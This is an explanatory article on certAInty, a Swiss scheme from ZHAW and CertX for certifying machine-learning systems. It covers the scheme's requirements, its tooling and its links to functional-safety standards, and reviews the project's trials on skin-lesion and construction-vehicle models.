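# certAInty, the AI certification scheme developed by ZHAW and CertX

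## The partners and what they proposed, 2018 to 2022

certAInty was a Swiss applied research project that ran from November 2022 to December 2024 and produced a scheme, also called certAInty, for assessing and certifying systems that use machine learning. Two institutes of the Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW), the Institute of Applied Mathematics and Physics (IAMP) and the Centre for Artificial Intelligence (CAI), developed it with CertX, a certification company in Fribourg. The partners expected the EU's AI Act to make certification compulsory for some AI systems, and they wanted a method ready. Their scheme divides trustworthiness into four main dimensions (reliability, transparency, autonomy and control, and safety), lists what an applicant has to achieve under each, and links those requirements to technical tests of the model. They tried parts of it on example systems, among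 them one that detects construction vehicles in photographs. According to ZHAW, CertX now uses the framework as the basis for its AI assessment services.

### What a certificate attests

In a profile of CertX from about 2021, SNV, the Swiss standards association, used the example of a car's clutch. The driver of a manual car can press the clutch to stop the engine driving the wheels, whatever else has gone wrong. An electric car has no clutch, so the manufacturer has to show that the control system can be trusted. If a pedal sensor fails, the electronics and software have to detect the fault and cut the torque. Functional safety is the part of the car's safety that depends on control and protection functions like this one working correctly, so it doesn't include the strength of the bodywork in a crash. IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety in electrical and electronic systems,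 and ISO 26262 is its counterpart for road vehicles.

Any procedure for showing that the drive controller meets ISO 26262 is a conformity assessment, including one that the maker carries out itself. If an independent company examines the controller and confirms in writing that it complies, that is certification. Accreditation is a national authority's confirmation that the independent company is competent to make such judgements. In Switzerland, the Swiss Accreditation Service (SAS), part of the State Secretariat for Economic Affairs (SECO), grants accreditation. According to SECO's *Frequently asked questions regarding accreditation*, SAS accredits a body for a defined scope, normally checks on it every year, and renews the accreditation after five years at the latest. Some EU product laws also require a notified body, an assessor that a government has designated for the purpose and that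 usually needs accreditation as well.

Product certifiers work under ISO/IEC 17065. They may use tests, inspections, audits or a combination, and according to SECO's *Certification body for products, processes and services SCESp* they must keep consulting clearly separate from certifying. SAS generally accepts a certification system as suitable for accreditation if it is a national or international standard. For a private scheme, SAS must verify the suitability before a certifier can apply for accreditation to use it. This matters for certAInty because a good scheme and an accredited certifier on the team are not enough to produce accredited certificates.

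The drive controller is fairly easy to assess. An engineer writes a rule (if the two pedal sensors disagree by more than a set amount, the controller cuts the torque), a programmer implements it in a few lines of code, and a tester triggers the condition. The assessor can trace the requirement through the code to the test result.

When a car uses a neural network to recognise pedestrians, nobody writes the rules the network follows. Training sets a very large number of numerical weights from example images, so there is no line-by-line specification to compare with the code, and an assessor cannot tell from the weights that the training images contained hardly any snow. In *Certification Scheme For Artificial Intelligence Based Systems*, a paper from the project, Billeter, Brunner and colleagues (2024) attribute the difference from conventional software to the model's probabilistic decisions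 and their heavy dependence on the quantity and quality of the training data. The network typically outputs a score, and it will sometimes be wrong even when no component has failed. An assessor therefore has to ask how often it is wrong, under which conditions, and whether the test images resemble the roads on which the car will drive.

### CertX before the project

CertX grew out of the School of Engineering and Architecture of Fribourg (HEIA-FR), which set up ROSAS, a centre for robust and safe systems, in 2015 with the manufacturers Johnson Electric, Liebherr Machines Bulle and Meggitt. Berns (2018) reported the founding of CertX in the centre's June newsletter, under the title *New Partnership with BRUSA Elektronik and Cert-X*. The canton of Fribourg was the majority shareholder, through the local branch of the University of Applied Sciences and Arts of Western Switzerland (HES-SO),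 to which HEIA-FR belongs.

SGS, the Swiss testing and inspection group that bought CertX in December 2024, has published two accounts of the company's origin. SGS (2024) called it a spin-off from the University of Fribourg, while SGS's *CertX Selected for the EU's EUR 7.3 Million RobustifAI Project* (2025) credits the School of Engineering, which is a different institution. The later account is right. Berns's report from the time supports it, and ROSAS lists CertX among its spin-offs. Jacques Genoud, the general director of the Fribourg branch of HES-SO, also called CertX a ROSAS spin-off when his institution sold its shares.

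SAS accredited CertX effective 25 February 2020, under the number SCESp0129. The prefix SCESp denotes a certifier of products, processes and services. HEIA-FR's *CertX accreditation* (2020) describes CertX as the first Swiss certification body for functional safety and cybersecurity. ZHAW used nearly the same words when it announced certAInty, adding "of industrial systems".

CertX's SAS accreditation almost certainly did not cover AI in 2022. HEIA-FR's notice mentions only functional safety and cybersecurity. Bayern Innovativ's *CertX GmbH*, an undated profile of the firm's German company, names standards for functional safety (IEC 61508 and ISO 26262) and cybersecurity (ISO 21434 and IEC 62443), but lists artificial intelligence only as a technology, without a standard. In August 2026, GGBA's *CertX and SGS join NVIDIA's robotics safety program* still described the accreditation in terms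 of functional safety and cybersecurity, although it counted AI among the company's specialities. A small doubt remains because none of these sources is the binding document, which is the detailed scope list that SAS keeps for each body.

CertX had five employees at the time of the SNV profile and ten when SGS bought it. In its first full year it trained and certified roughly 100 engineers in automotive functional safety, and the Federal Office of Transport recognised it as an assessor for railway safety. Its staff also represented Switzerland in the work on ISO 21448. That standard covers vehicle functions that, much like machine-learning models, can cause harm without any fault, for instance because a camera system misreads a scene.

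Jens Henkner, then chief executive of CertX, already wanted to certify neural networks by regulating how developers build them, with a second person checking each step, complete documentation and clean data. Official standards hardly existed, and in the SNV profile he describes neural networks as effectively black boxes once development is over. To replace a human driver, AI would have to show that it makes no more errors than people do and has no systematic ones, and proving this on the road would take more testing than any development budget allows.

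This is a natural position for a functional-safety assessor. Bayern Innovativ's profile similarly states that testing can often confirm that a simple electronic product is safe, but that a complex one also needs a thorough development process. For a learned model, however, a thorough process is not enough. A team can document every step and still train a network that misses excavators in fog, and an audit of the paperwork might not reveal the problem. Someone also has to test the model, which means deciding which tests to run and what result is good enough, and CertX had no established method for doing so.

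### Munich Re and CertAI

At the end of 2021 the reinsurer Munich Re bought the CertX shares held by the Fribourg branch of HES-SO and became the company's largest single shareholder, according to Startupticker's *Munich Re becomes a shareholder in CertX*. The announcements do not give the size of the stake. On 17 May 2022 Munich Re launched CertAI, an AI assessment service with a name confusingly similar to certAInty (Munich Re, *CertAI*, 2022).

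CertAI is a commercial service that predates certAInty. It examines AI systems that are finished or already in use for six factors: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, robustness, functional and cyber security, and data protection. Munich Re contributed its experience of industrial risk, and CertX its experience of certification. The third partner, Fraunhofer IAIS, is a German research institute that had written one of the first guidelines for turning the idea of trustworthy AI into requirements a company can work with. Munich Re called CertAI a "validation service" whose results a company could show to clients, investors and supervisory authorities. ZHAW used a stronger term, calling it a certification programme.

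The insurer already sold aiSure, which covers the financial loss when an AI application performs worse than it should. Its chief data officer, Fabian Winter, expected CertAI to improve the company's ability to assess AI risks for insurance. Henkner looked forward to business ideas that would combine certification with insurance.

ZHAW stated that the results of certAInty would strengthen CertAI, and the two are similar. Billeter and colleagues list the six dimensions of Fraunhofer's assessment catalogue as fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and privacy. These match CertAI's six factors almost one for one. certAInty covers four of the six dimensions, leaving out fairness and privacy, which *AI Assessment in Practice* (Frischknecht-Gruber, Denzel and colleagues, 2024) postpones to a later stage. The project seems to have adopted a framework that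 CertX was already using and set out to supply detailed tests for part of it, though ZHAW does not describe the relationship this way.

### The grant and the team

The money came through Innosuisse, the Swiss innovation agency, which supports projects that a research institution carries out with a company or other organisation. ZHAW was the research partner and CertX was the implementation partner, the one that intends to use the result. Innosuisse's *Innovation project with implementation partner* describes the current procedure, in which two independent experts assess each application and the agency's Innovation Council then decides. The experts consider novelty and method, but also the sales and earnings the result might bring, so a certification scheme would have been a poor candidate without a certifier that meant to sell it.

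Under the current rules, the company bears 40 to 60% of the total cost and also pays at least 5% of the total in cash towards the research partner's expenses. certAInty probably fell under the older rules, under which the two sides split the budget equally and the company's cash payment was 10% of the Innosuisse funding. *More flexibility for Innosuisse innovation projects* (2022), a notice from USI, the university in Lugano, announced the change on 15 November 2022, the month certAInty started.

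ZHAW's *certAInty*, the official project entry, gives the number 101.650 IP-ICT, the dates November 2022 to December 2024 and a project budget of CHF 753,657. It does not state Innosuisse's share. If the budget is the total cost and the older rules applied, CertX was responsible for about CHF 377,000, a serious commitment for a firm of its size, and paid about CHF 38,000 in cash. Most of a company's contribution under such an arrangement is its own staff's working time.

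Ricardo Chavarriaga of the CAI led the project, with Joanna Weng of the IAMP and Arman Iranfar of CertX as co-leads. The CAI group also included Frank-Peter Schilling, Philipp Denzel, Yann Billeter and Oliver Forster. Monika Reif, Carmen Frischknecht-Gruber and Stefan Brunner worked with Weng at the IAMP, according to the affiliations on the project poster *certAInty* (Denzel, Forster and colleagues, 2025). Marco Repetto and Amin Amini joined Iranfar from CertX. ZHAW lists three more team members, Thilo Stadelmann, Paul-Philipp Luley and Wolfgang Stefani, for a total of fifteen. The project entry names CertX as the only partner.

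### The proposal

ZHAW announced certAInty alongside two other projects, one on sorting out defective plastic parts during production and one on a test site for drones and robots. The case for certAInty was that regulation would soon require certain AI systems to have a certificate, but certification bodies lacked the means to evaluate all aspects of such a system. ZHAW's *New projects aim at enabling the practical adoption of trustworthy AI* lists autonomy and control, transparency, reliability and safety as examples of aspects these bodies could not yet fully assess.

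The partners proposed a framework in two parts. The first covers a company's processes for developing and operating an AI system, such as how it manages documents and handles changes. CertX already knew this kind of work, which was close to what Henkner had recommended. The second sets requirements and technical criteria for the system itself. ZHAW saw the main innovation as the technical methods the project would develop for verifying data management, model validation and explainability (how far people can understand why a model produced a given output). An assessor would be able to run these methods on the model in addition to reviewing the developer's files.

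A fuller plan followed soon after the start. Weng, Reif and colleagues (2023), in *certAInty*, presented it as a poster at a symposium in Winterthur on 11 January 2023. The scheme would cover an AI system's whole life, from data and development through testing to operation, and it would take account of developers, users, auditors and authorities. The team meant to work in rounds:

1. Draft the main objectives that a system has to meet in order to conform with EU legislation.
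2. Identify the means of compliance for each objective, meaning the processes, documents or technical methods by which an applicant can show that it has met the objective.
3. Find algorithms and other technical methods that can check those requirements, and improve them where necessary.
4. Try the scheme and the methods on use cases from the limited-risk and high-risk categories of the AI Act.

The third step carried the most technical risk. Researchers had published many ways to measure a model's robustness or explain its outputs, but a certifier needs methods that run in reasonable time on the information an applicant is willing to share, and it must be able to defend its choice of method to a client who fails. The fourth step was the most ambitiously worded. According to the poster, the trials would yield "a fully validated solution".

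The timetable also relied on the EU adopting the AI Act in early 2023, the date predicted in the poster. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, when the project had five months left, so the partners had to write much of the scheme while the text of the law was still changing.

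## How the scheme was built, 2023 to 2024

### The 2023 framework

The structure of certAInty first appeared in a 2023 conference paper from the IAMP, *A Comprehensive Framework for Ensuring the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* (Brunner, Frischknecht-Gruber et al.). The paper adapted Fraunhofer IAIS's 2021 assessment catalogue. All four authors belonged to the certAInty team.

Under Fraunhofer's procedure, an assessor estimates the risk for each of the catalogue's six dimensions and drops any where the risk is low. For the others, the assessor sets objectives, checks whether the developer's measures are enough to meet them, and then considers the dimensions together.

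The IAMP group kept the six dimensions but changed the order of work. Its assessment starts with the risk of the whole application under the draft AI Act, then covers the data, because one flaw in a data set can cause problems in several dimensions. For example, a model trained on images that rarely show a certain group of people may be both unreliable and unfair. Without a separate part on data, the framework would need the same requirement twice. The group also added requirements on auditability and on changes after deployment. A model can drift because its developer keeps training it on new data, and even an unchanged model can become unsuitable when the law or the hardware around it changes.

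Brunner and colleagues concluded that an assessor has to examine the AI application technically as well as the development process. This requirement went further than Henkner's plan for certifying neural networks.

### From 38 documents to requirements

ZHAW and CertX then analysed 38 regulations, standards and guidance documents. According to Frischknecht-Gruber and colleagues, these included work by ISO/IEC's committee on AI, the IEEE and the EU's aviation regulator EASA, as well as the German standardisation roadmap by DIN and DKE, and EU legislation. The team relied partly on guidance because many of the relevant standards were still unfinished.

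*Towards the Certification of AI-based Systems*, a May 2024 conference paper by Denzel, Brunner and colleagues, describes EASA's guidance on machine learning as one of the main precursors of the scheme. The life cycle on ZHAW's 2025 poster is adapted from EASA's. After a risk assessment, the developer divides the system's requirements between the AI component and the conventional components. The developer then prepares the data, trains and verifies the model, integrates it, and checks the requirements again, first for the AI component and then for the system around it. Monitoring continues until the system is retired.

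Denzel and colleagues found that existing certification initiatives described processes in detail but were vague about how to test a model. They derive tests from the law in several steps. For example, the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust. The corresponding objective is to verify the trained model under the conditions in which it should work, and to document the result. The means of compliance (MOCs) are tests on clean data, on data with disturbances such as sensor noise, on edge cases such as unusual light, and on combinations of these. The applicant then chooses an algorithm, such as one that adds random noise to the pixels.

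The finished scheme keeps these algorithms separate from the requirements. The first part contains the objectives, criteria and MOCs, and the second is guidance that links them to technical methods. When researchers publish a better robustness test, the team can add it to the guidance without rewriting the requirement. In the original proposal, the first part covered the company's processes and the second covered the AI system, but in the published scheme the first part contains the requirements for both.

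For some objectives the guidance has to supply nearly everything. Frischknecht-Gruber and colleagues give the example of an objective on explainability, under which the applicant should identify and document methods that satisfy the system's explainability needs. It has four MOCs:

- Document the methods that provide explanations, and choose the type and scope of explanation in proportion to what the stakeholders need.
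- State the rules behind the current decision, such as the branches that a decision tree followed.
- For a linear regression model, state which attributes mattered most, for instance those with the largest absolute coefficients once the inputs are on a common scale.
- For white-box models, whose inner workings people can read, use suitable interpretability methods.

Most of this list concerns models that people can already understand. Only the first item, on documentation, clearly applies to a deep neural network. Denzel and colleagues provide a series of questions to help the applicant choose an explanation method. The applicant considers whether the explanation concerns the data or the model, and whether people can read the model directly or need a separate method after training. The other questions are whether the explanation should cover one prediction or the model's overall behaviour,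 and what form it should take, such as a map of influential pixels, a set of typical examples, or a simpler model that imitates the original.

For a doctor looking at one image of a skin lesion, the answers lead to a method such as SHAP, which gives each pixel a number showing how much it pushed the model towards or away from a given diagnosis. An assessor can check that the applicant chose the method sensibly, but checking that the explanation reflects what the model does is much harder. Denzel and colleagues acknowledge that research on metrics for explanations is still lacking, and none of the four MOCs sets a minimum quality for an explanation.

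### Operating conditions and types of input

Reliability depends on where and how people use the system, so the applicant must define an operational design domain (ODD). The term comes from automated driving. Billeter and colleagues use the example of a car that may drive itself only on clear days and on highways, and never on one-way streets. certAInty extends the idea to other AI systems. Developers can use a detailed ODD to work out which inputs to expect, and the scheme sorts these inputs into three cases.

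Suppose the ODD for a construction-site camera covers daylight and snowfall. Slight sensor noise on a clear day belongs to the regular case, in which the model should work reliably despite small disturbances. Heavy snow belongs to the robustness case, which covers large disturbances that the applicant still has to expect. This case also includes adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an image to mislead the model. A photograph taken at night is out of domain. The model may well get it wrong, so the applicant concentrates on catching such inputs and limiting the damage. Brunner and colleagues had called the three cases regular, irregular and error.

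The scheme treats uncertainty as a separate area of reliability. If a model assigns 90% confidence to each of 100 predictions, about 90 of them should be correct. A model that is often wrong but assigns low confidence to its wrong predictions may be safer than a slightly more accurate one that always assigns high confidence, provided the rest of the system uses the confidence score.

The applicant's choice of where to draw the boundary of the ODD strongly affects what it has to show. A company that leaves fog out no longer has to show that its model finds excavators in fog, only that the system handles foggy images acceptably. The certificate then covers less, and a buyer who doesn't read the ODD may not notice.

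The applicant also sets much of the standard for performance. One reliability objective has three MOCs, under which the applicant chooses suitable metrics for each task, states the expected performance on the training, validation and test data, and justifies the choice of metrics. A single pass mark for all systems would make little sense, because an error rate that is harmless in software that counts trucks could be intolerable in software that controls a brake. But the certifier must then decide whether the applicant's target is strict enough, and two certifiers could reasonably disagree.

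### Levels of human involvement

For human oversight, which the earlier papers call autonomy and control, the assessor first places the system in one of four levels. Brunner and colleagues had already defined them in 2023:

- Human control: the AI only assists, and a person makes every decision and starts every action.
- Human-in-the-loop: the AI acts partly on its own but needs a person to operate it or confirm its decisions.
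- Human-on-the-loop: the AI works alone under normal conditions, while a person monitors it and can override it at any time.
- Human-out-of-the-loop: the AI handles every situation, including errors and unexpected events. The user only decides whether to use it and gives general commands, such as a car's destination.

The objectives then cover mechanisms for monitoring and control, people's ability to make their own decisions, and the traceability of the AI's decisions. The second matters because a level describes the system's design, which may not match how people behave. A doctor who accepts every suggestion from a diagnostic tool is still formally at the level of human control. An assessor would have to study doctors using the tool to find out whether this happens, and Frischknecht-Gruber and colleagues concede that assessing such aspects is difficult to automate and lacks established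 methods and metrics.

### The published counts

Frischknecht-Gruber and colleagues give the most complete breakdown of the scheme:

| Area | Objectives | MOCs |
|---|---:|---:|
| General | 5 | 14 |
| Human oversight | 62 | 65 |
| Transparency | 29 | 53 |
| Reliability | 36 | 105 |
| Safety | 2 | 6 |
| Cybersecurity | 5 | 17 |
| Total | 139 | 260 |

Human oversight has the most objectives but just over one MOC per objective, while reliability has almost three. So these numbers are a poor guide to how thoroughly the scheme covers an area.

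The objectives and MOCs also changed during the project. According to Billeter and colleagues, the first version had 29 objectives and 100 MOCs for transparency, and 44 objectives and 156 MOCs for reliability. By the later count, the two areas together had 98 fewer MOCs. The team gives no reason, but it probably merged duplicates and moved shared requirements into the general group. Denzel and colleagues report more than 230 objectives and about 250 MOCs. Their MOC figure is close to the totals of both versions, but their objectives figure matches neither, so they may have counted objectives differently.

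Sources also differ on what the count of technical methods covers. Billeter and colleagues identified more than 55 metrics and 95 methods for reliability alone. They selected 35 metrics and 50 methods for trials, based on relevance, running time, and the computing power and information each one needs. Frischknecht-Gruber and colleagues repeat these figures for reliability, but elsewhere in their paper they describe the 95 methods as also covering transparency, explainability, safety and security. ZHAW's poster uses this wider description too. The narrower one is probably right, because Billeter and colleagues explain what they counted and how they chose from it.

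The team planned to add data governance before fairness and data privacy, which it had postponed. Its work on fairness could start from the 2023 framework, which already included requirements to identify groups at risk of discrimination and to choose a suitable definition of fairness. The 2025 poster lists data governance and fairness among the properties the scheme can assess, but gives no counts. *Assessment tool for trustworthy AI systems*, a 2025 paper in ZHAW's publication list, covers workflows for checking compliance and may contain newer counts.

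### Jira and the automated pipeline

The team compared tools for tracking several hundred linked requirements and chose Jira, a project-tracking program from Atlassian with a free basic version. In the generic project, each objective is an entry with its MOCs attached below it. Every entry records details such as life-cycle phase, risk level, source documents and approval status.

For each new client, the certifier copies the generic project and adapts it, keeping only the objectives that apply to the client's system. The assessor compares the system and its evidence with each MOC, and the results support the final decision on a certificate. Jira keeps a history of changes, so an auditor can reconstruct how the assessment developed.

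A separate pipeline produces some of the technical evidence, following MLOps, the engineering practice of versioning, testing and monitoring models together with their data. It works roughly as follows:

1. A developer changes the model's code, which Git and GitHub track, or the data, which Oxen tracks.
2. The change automatically starts new training and evaluation runs. GitHub Actions and Apache Airflow schedule and monitor the work.
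3. The pipeline runs tests from open-source toolboxes, such as ART for adversarial attacks, UQ360 for uncertainty and captum for explanations, along with code from academic papers.
4. MLflow records the model's parameters and the experiments, and the pipeline stores the outputs under a version number.

Rerunning the tests is important because retraining changes the model's weights, so earlier results may no longer apply. Developers can use the pipeline to check their own work continuously, and certifiers can use it to test a client's model. Denzel and colleagues packaged it to run on any workstation or computing cluster, so a company can run the tests without sending confidential data to a cloud service.

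The pipeline automates the tests, but many MOCs concern processes and documents that a person has to read. Frischknecht-Gruber and colleagues therefore overstate what it does when they write that automating the certification process reduces human error. Rerunning the tests also does not show whether the test data are good. If a client's images all come from one sunny building site, the pipeline will produce the same inflated score each time.

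### Comparison with functional-safety norms

The IAMP had practical experience with classical safety standards. In a presentation, Weng described how ZHAW designed and built a beam interlock system for the European Spallation Source, a neutron research facility in Sweden, and assessed its hardware under IEC 61508 and a related standard.

Norms of this kind require more rigour where the risk is higher. Under ISO 26262, engineers analyse the hazards of a vehicle function, set safety goals and assign each goal an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D. These levels determine how rigorous the analysis, design and verification must be, according to *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026). IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs), which also limit how often a safety function may fail dangerously. A function that runs continuously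 at SIL 3 must average less than one dangerous failure in ten million hours.

certAInty has much in common with this approach. The applicant classifies the system's risk, the certifier verifies the classification, and a higher risk leads to a stricter assessment. The requirements follow the system through its life cycle, and the assessor can trace each piece of evidence to an objective. The risk classes, however, are the AI Act's minimal, limited and high. Software that ranks job applicants and a camera that stops a machine near a worker can both be high-risk, but only the camera needs a limit on dangerous failures. None of the four papers that describe the scheme's structure maps its objectives to SILs or ASILs.

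Safety also has only two objectives, which is few for a project whose industrial partner specialised in functional safety. But much of the evidence that a safety engineer would want, such as how a detector performs in snow, comes under reliability. Frischknecht-Gruber and colleagues also expect the risk assessment to draw on the standards of the client's industry, and CertX could assess the rest of a machine under IEC 61508. The published scheme lacks a step that connects its own assessment to the one under IEC 61508, for example by working out how many missed detections a given SIL allows.

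International committees were working on this problem at the same time. ISO/IEC published the technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence*, in January 2024. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. The second arrangement can make certification much easier. If a simple light barrier stops a robot regardless of its neural network's output, the safety case can depend mainly on the barrier.

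The specification for road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, followed in December 2024, the month certAInty ended. ISO's catalogue entry, *Road vehicles* (2024), now marks it for revision. Engineers use it together with ISO 26262 and with ISO 21448, the standard on harm that occurs without a fault. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) describes how they assign specific safety requirements to the AI system within the ordinary ISO 26262 development cycle. This is close to the connecting step that certAInty lacks.

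According to *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026), both documents also call for an assurance argument. The developer starts from the claim that the system is acceptably safe and breaks it into smaller claims until evidence can confirm each one. Locherer and colleagues consider ticking off long lists of requirements insufficient for an AI system. Their criticism applies at least in part to certAInty, because a client could satisfy every MOC without anyone having shown that the remaining risk is tolerable. The 2023 framework did end with an overall assessment of whether the risk had fallen far enough. The later papers do not explain how to combine the individual results into such a judgement, and Frischknecht-Gruber and colleagues describe aggregating AI risks as difficult.

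ISO/IEC is preparing a successor to TR 5469, the TS 22440 series, which will contain requirements, unlike TR 5469. It was still in draft in spring 2026, when the comment period for its third part, *Artificial intelligence*, closed on 11 April. The series matters for CertX's core business because the draft third edition of IEC 61508, published by the British standards body BSI, would apply to some AI software only in combination with TS 22440. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition. If the final edition keeps this clause, a client that wants a SIL for such software will also have to meet TS 22440. certAInty's tests could supply some of the evidence but could not replace TS 22440.

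## The published trials on medical and construction images, 2024

In 2024 the certAInty team published two trials of the scheme. Denzel and colleagues assessed a model that classifies images of skin lesions, and Billeter and colleagues assessed one that finds construction vehicles in photographs. The researchers had trained both models on public images, so they both developed and assessed them. The skin-lesion paper covers six objectives, and the construction paper covers two. Neither trial ended in a certification decision.

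### Explaining a skin-lesion diagnosis

The skin-lesion trial used ISIC2019, a public set of 25,331 close-up images in nine diagnostic categories, including melanoma. The model was EfficientNetV2B0, a small image-recognition network already trained on general photographs. The team added a classification stage and trained it for 35 passes through the data, but did not try to maximize accuracy. Weng's *Trusting Artificial Intelligence in Safety Critical Systems* describes a clinic where a camera feeds images to the model, and a physician interprets the output and decides on treatment.

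The transparency assessment had three steps:

1. Define the stakeholders. The team chose physicians and the developer.
2. Define what each needs. Both need explanations of single predictions, and the developer also needs one of the model's overall behaviour.
3. Choose suitable methods and justify them. The team chose SHAP for single predictions and class activation maximisation for overall behaviour.

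SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a team's winnings among its players according to their contributions. Here the players are patches of the image and the winnings are the model's score for a diagnosis. For example, the melanoma score might be 0.2 with the whole lesion hidden, 0.5 with only its border visible, 0.3 with only its centre visible, and 0.9 with both visible. Revealing the border adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.6 if the centre is already visible, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.45. The centre gets 0.25 by the same method, and the two values add up to the rise from 0.2 to 0.9. A real image has too many patches for the software to try every order, so it estimates the values.

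Denzel and colleagues show the result for a single image of a melanoma. Malignant lesions tend to be asymmetric, with a poorly defined border and irregular colour, and the authors judged by eye that the SHAP values seem to fit these signs overall. Weng showed her audience two SHAP maps, one calculated from gradients and one from patches, and asked which a physician would trust. The trial did not test this, since no physician took part in the published assessment.

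A plausible explanation map can also mislead the assessor. TÜV Austria, a testing and certification company, has audited AI systems already in production. Its white paper *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) lists overconfidence in a model as a typical mistake when an explanation method highlights the centre of the object.

Class activation maximisation starts with an arbitrary image and adjusts the pixels until the model's response for a class such as "malignant" is as strong as possible. The final pattern hints at what the model responds to. The team found clearly different patterns for a properly trained model and a badly configured one. That makes the method useful for debugging, although a developer would probably notice such a poor model from its error rate anyway.

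### Testing the skin-lesion model with noise and brightness

To assess reliability, the team chose accuracy and cross-entropy loss as its performance metrics, then tested the model within its operational design domain. The published tests cover noise from the camera's electronics, changes in brightness, and both together. The team ran 1,000 simulations on every test image at each strength of disturbance.

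The last step was to choose metrics for uncertainty. One was the expected calibration error (ECE), which compares the model's confidence with how often it is right. The assessor sorts the $n$ predictions into groups $B_m$ of similar confidence and calculates

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\right|$$

where acc is the share of correct predictions in a group and conf is the average confidence. Suppose a model makes 60 predictions with 90% confidence, of which 48 (80%) are correct, and 40 with 70% confidence, of which 26 (65%) are correct. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

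The other metric was the Brier score. In its usual form for several classes, it is

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k}\left(p_{ik}-y_{ik}\right)^2$$

where $p_{ik}$ is the probability the model gives to diagnosis $k$ for image $i$, and $y_{ik}$ is 1 for the correct diagnosis and 0 for the others. If a model gives three diagnoses probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the first is correct, the image scores 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.14. If the second is correct, it scores 0.49 + 0.64 + 0.01 = 1.14.

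Zero is the best value for both metrics, but it is harder to reach on the Brier score. A model that is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its Brier score is well above zero because it still makes mistakes. With nine diagnoses, a model that gave each the same probability would have a Brier score of 0.89.

Denzel and colleagues report these results:

| Disturbance | Mean accuracy (95% interval) | ECE | Brier score |
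|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Noise, 0.05 | 0.713 ± 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Noise, 0.1 | 0.697 ± 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Brightness, 0.1 | 0.726 ± 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Brightness, 0.2 | 0.711 ± 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| Both, milder levels | 0.691 ± 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| Both, stronger levels | 0.675 ± 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.57 |

Between the mild noise and the stronger combined disturbance, accuracy fell by less than four percentage points, but the ECE doubled and the Brier score nearly doubled. The confidence score becomes unreliable when the images are poor, which would be a problem for a clinic that uses it to decide which cases to send to a specialist. An assessor who looked only at accuracy would have missed this and concluded that the model was fairly robust. This is the best argument in either trial for assessing uncertainty separately.

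The intervals are harder to interpret. Taken literally, 0.675 ± 0.35 runs from 0.325 to 1.025, which exceeds the maximum possible accuracy of 1. Denzel and colleagues call them two-sided 95% confidence intervals based on the simulations, but give no formula. A confidence interval for accuracy usually reflects the limited number of test images. If these did, ±0.35 would correspond to a test on about seven images, and the ISIC2019 test set is far larger.

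The intervals widen as the disturbance gets stronger, so they probably reflect how often the model's answer for the same image changes between simulations. A symmetric interval calculated from that variation can easily extend past 1. If so, it would be a rough indicator of stability, which is how the paper uses it, but not a margin of error for accuracy on new patients, because noisy copies of one photograph all show the same lesion.

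Several results that a certifier would need are missing. The table has no row for undisturbed images, so a reader can't tell how much the disturbances reduced accuracy. The team's ODD includes brightness changes from −0.3 to 0.3, but the table has no results above 0.2 or for darker images. Denzel and colleagues say the assessor should compare the results with a performance goal, but they don't set one. They also don't report how many melanomas the model missed. Schweighofer and colleagues list relying on accuracy without precision and recall as a typical mistake. This matters here because a missed melanoma is much worse than an unnecessary check-up.

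### Detecting construction vehicles

Billeter and colleagues combined three public data sets into one of 12,963 construction site images, with about 15,000 labelled vehicles in seven classes. They used 85% of the images for training, 10% for validation (checking progress during training) and 5% for the final test. They trained YOLOv5, a widely used detector that draws boxes around objects and labels them in a single step.

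Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well a predicted box fits the true one. It is the area where the boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. If both boxes are 100 pixels square and the predicted one is 20 pixels too far to the right, the overlap is 8,000 pixels and the total area is 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. The assessor counts a box as correct if its IoU reaches a chosen threshold.

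Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the real vehicles it finds. If a detector draws 100 boxes, 90 of them correct, in images that contain 120 vehicles, its precision is 0.90 and its recall 0.75. Developers can usually increase precision by discarding low-confidence boxes, but the detector then misses more vehicles. Average precision summarises this trade-off as the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of average precision over the classes. mAP@50 uses an IoU threshold of 0.50, while mAP@50-95 averages the results for ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

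The performance goal was an average precision across the classes, in the simple sense of correct boxes, of more than 90%. Billeter and colleagues state that they chose this figure arbitrarily. The test results were as follows, with the number of test vehicles estimated as 5% of each class:

| Class | Test vehicles (approx.) | Precision | Recall | mAP@50 as printed | mAP@50-95 as printed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
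| Dump truck | 174 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Loader | 140 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Excavator | 190 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Roller | 142 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Mobile crane | 23 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Bulldozer | 46 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Grader | 39 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

The mean precision is about 0.87, so the model missed the goal. The team had trained it until it passed 0.90 on the validation images. Results on images that helped decide when to stop training tend to be too favourable, which is why developers keep a separate test set. Billeter and colleagues don't comment on the shortfall and go on to the robustness tests. In a real certification, the assessor would have had to stop here, or ask for a better model or a justified lower target.

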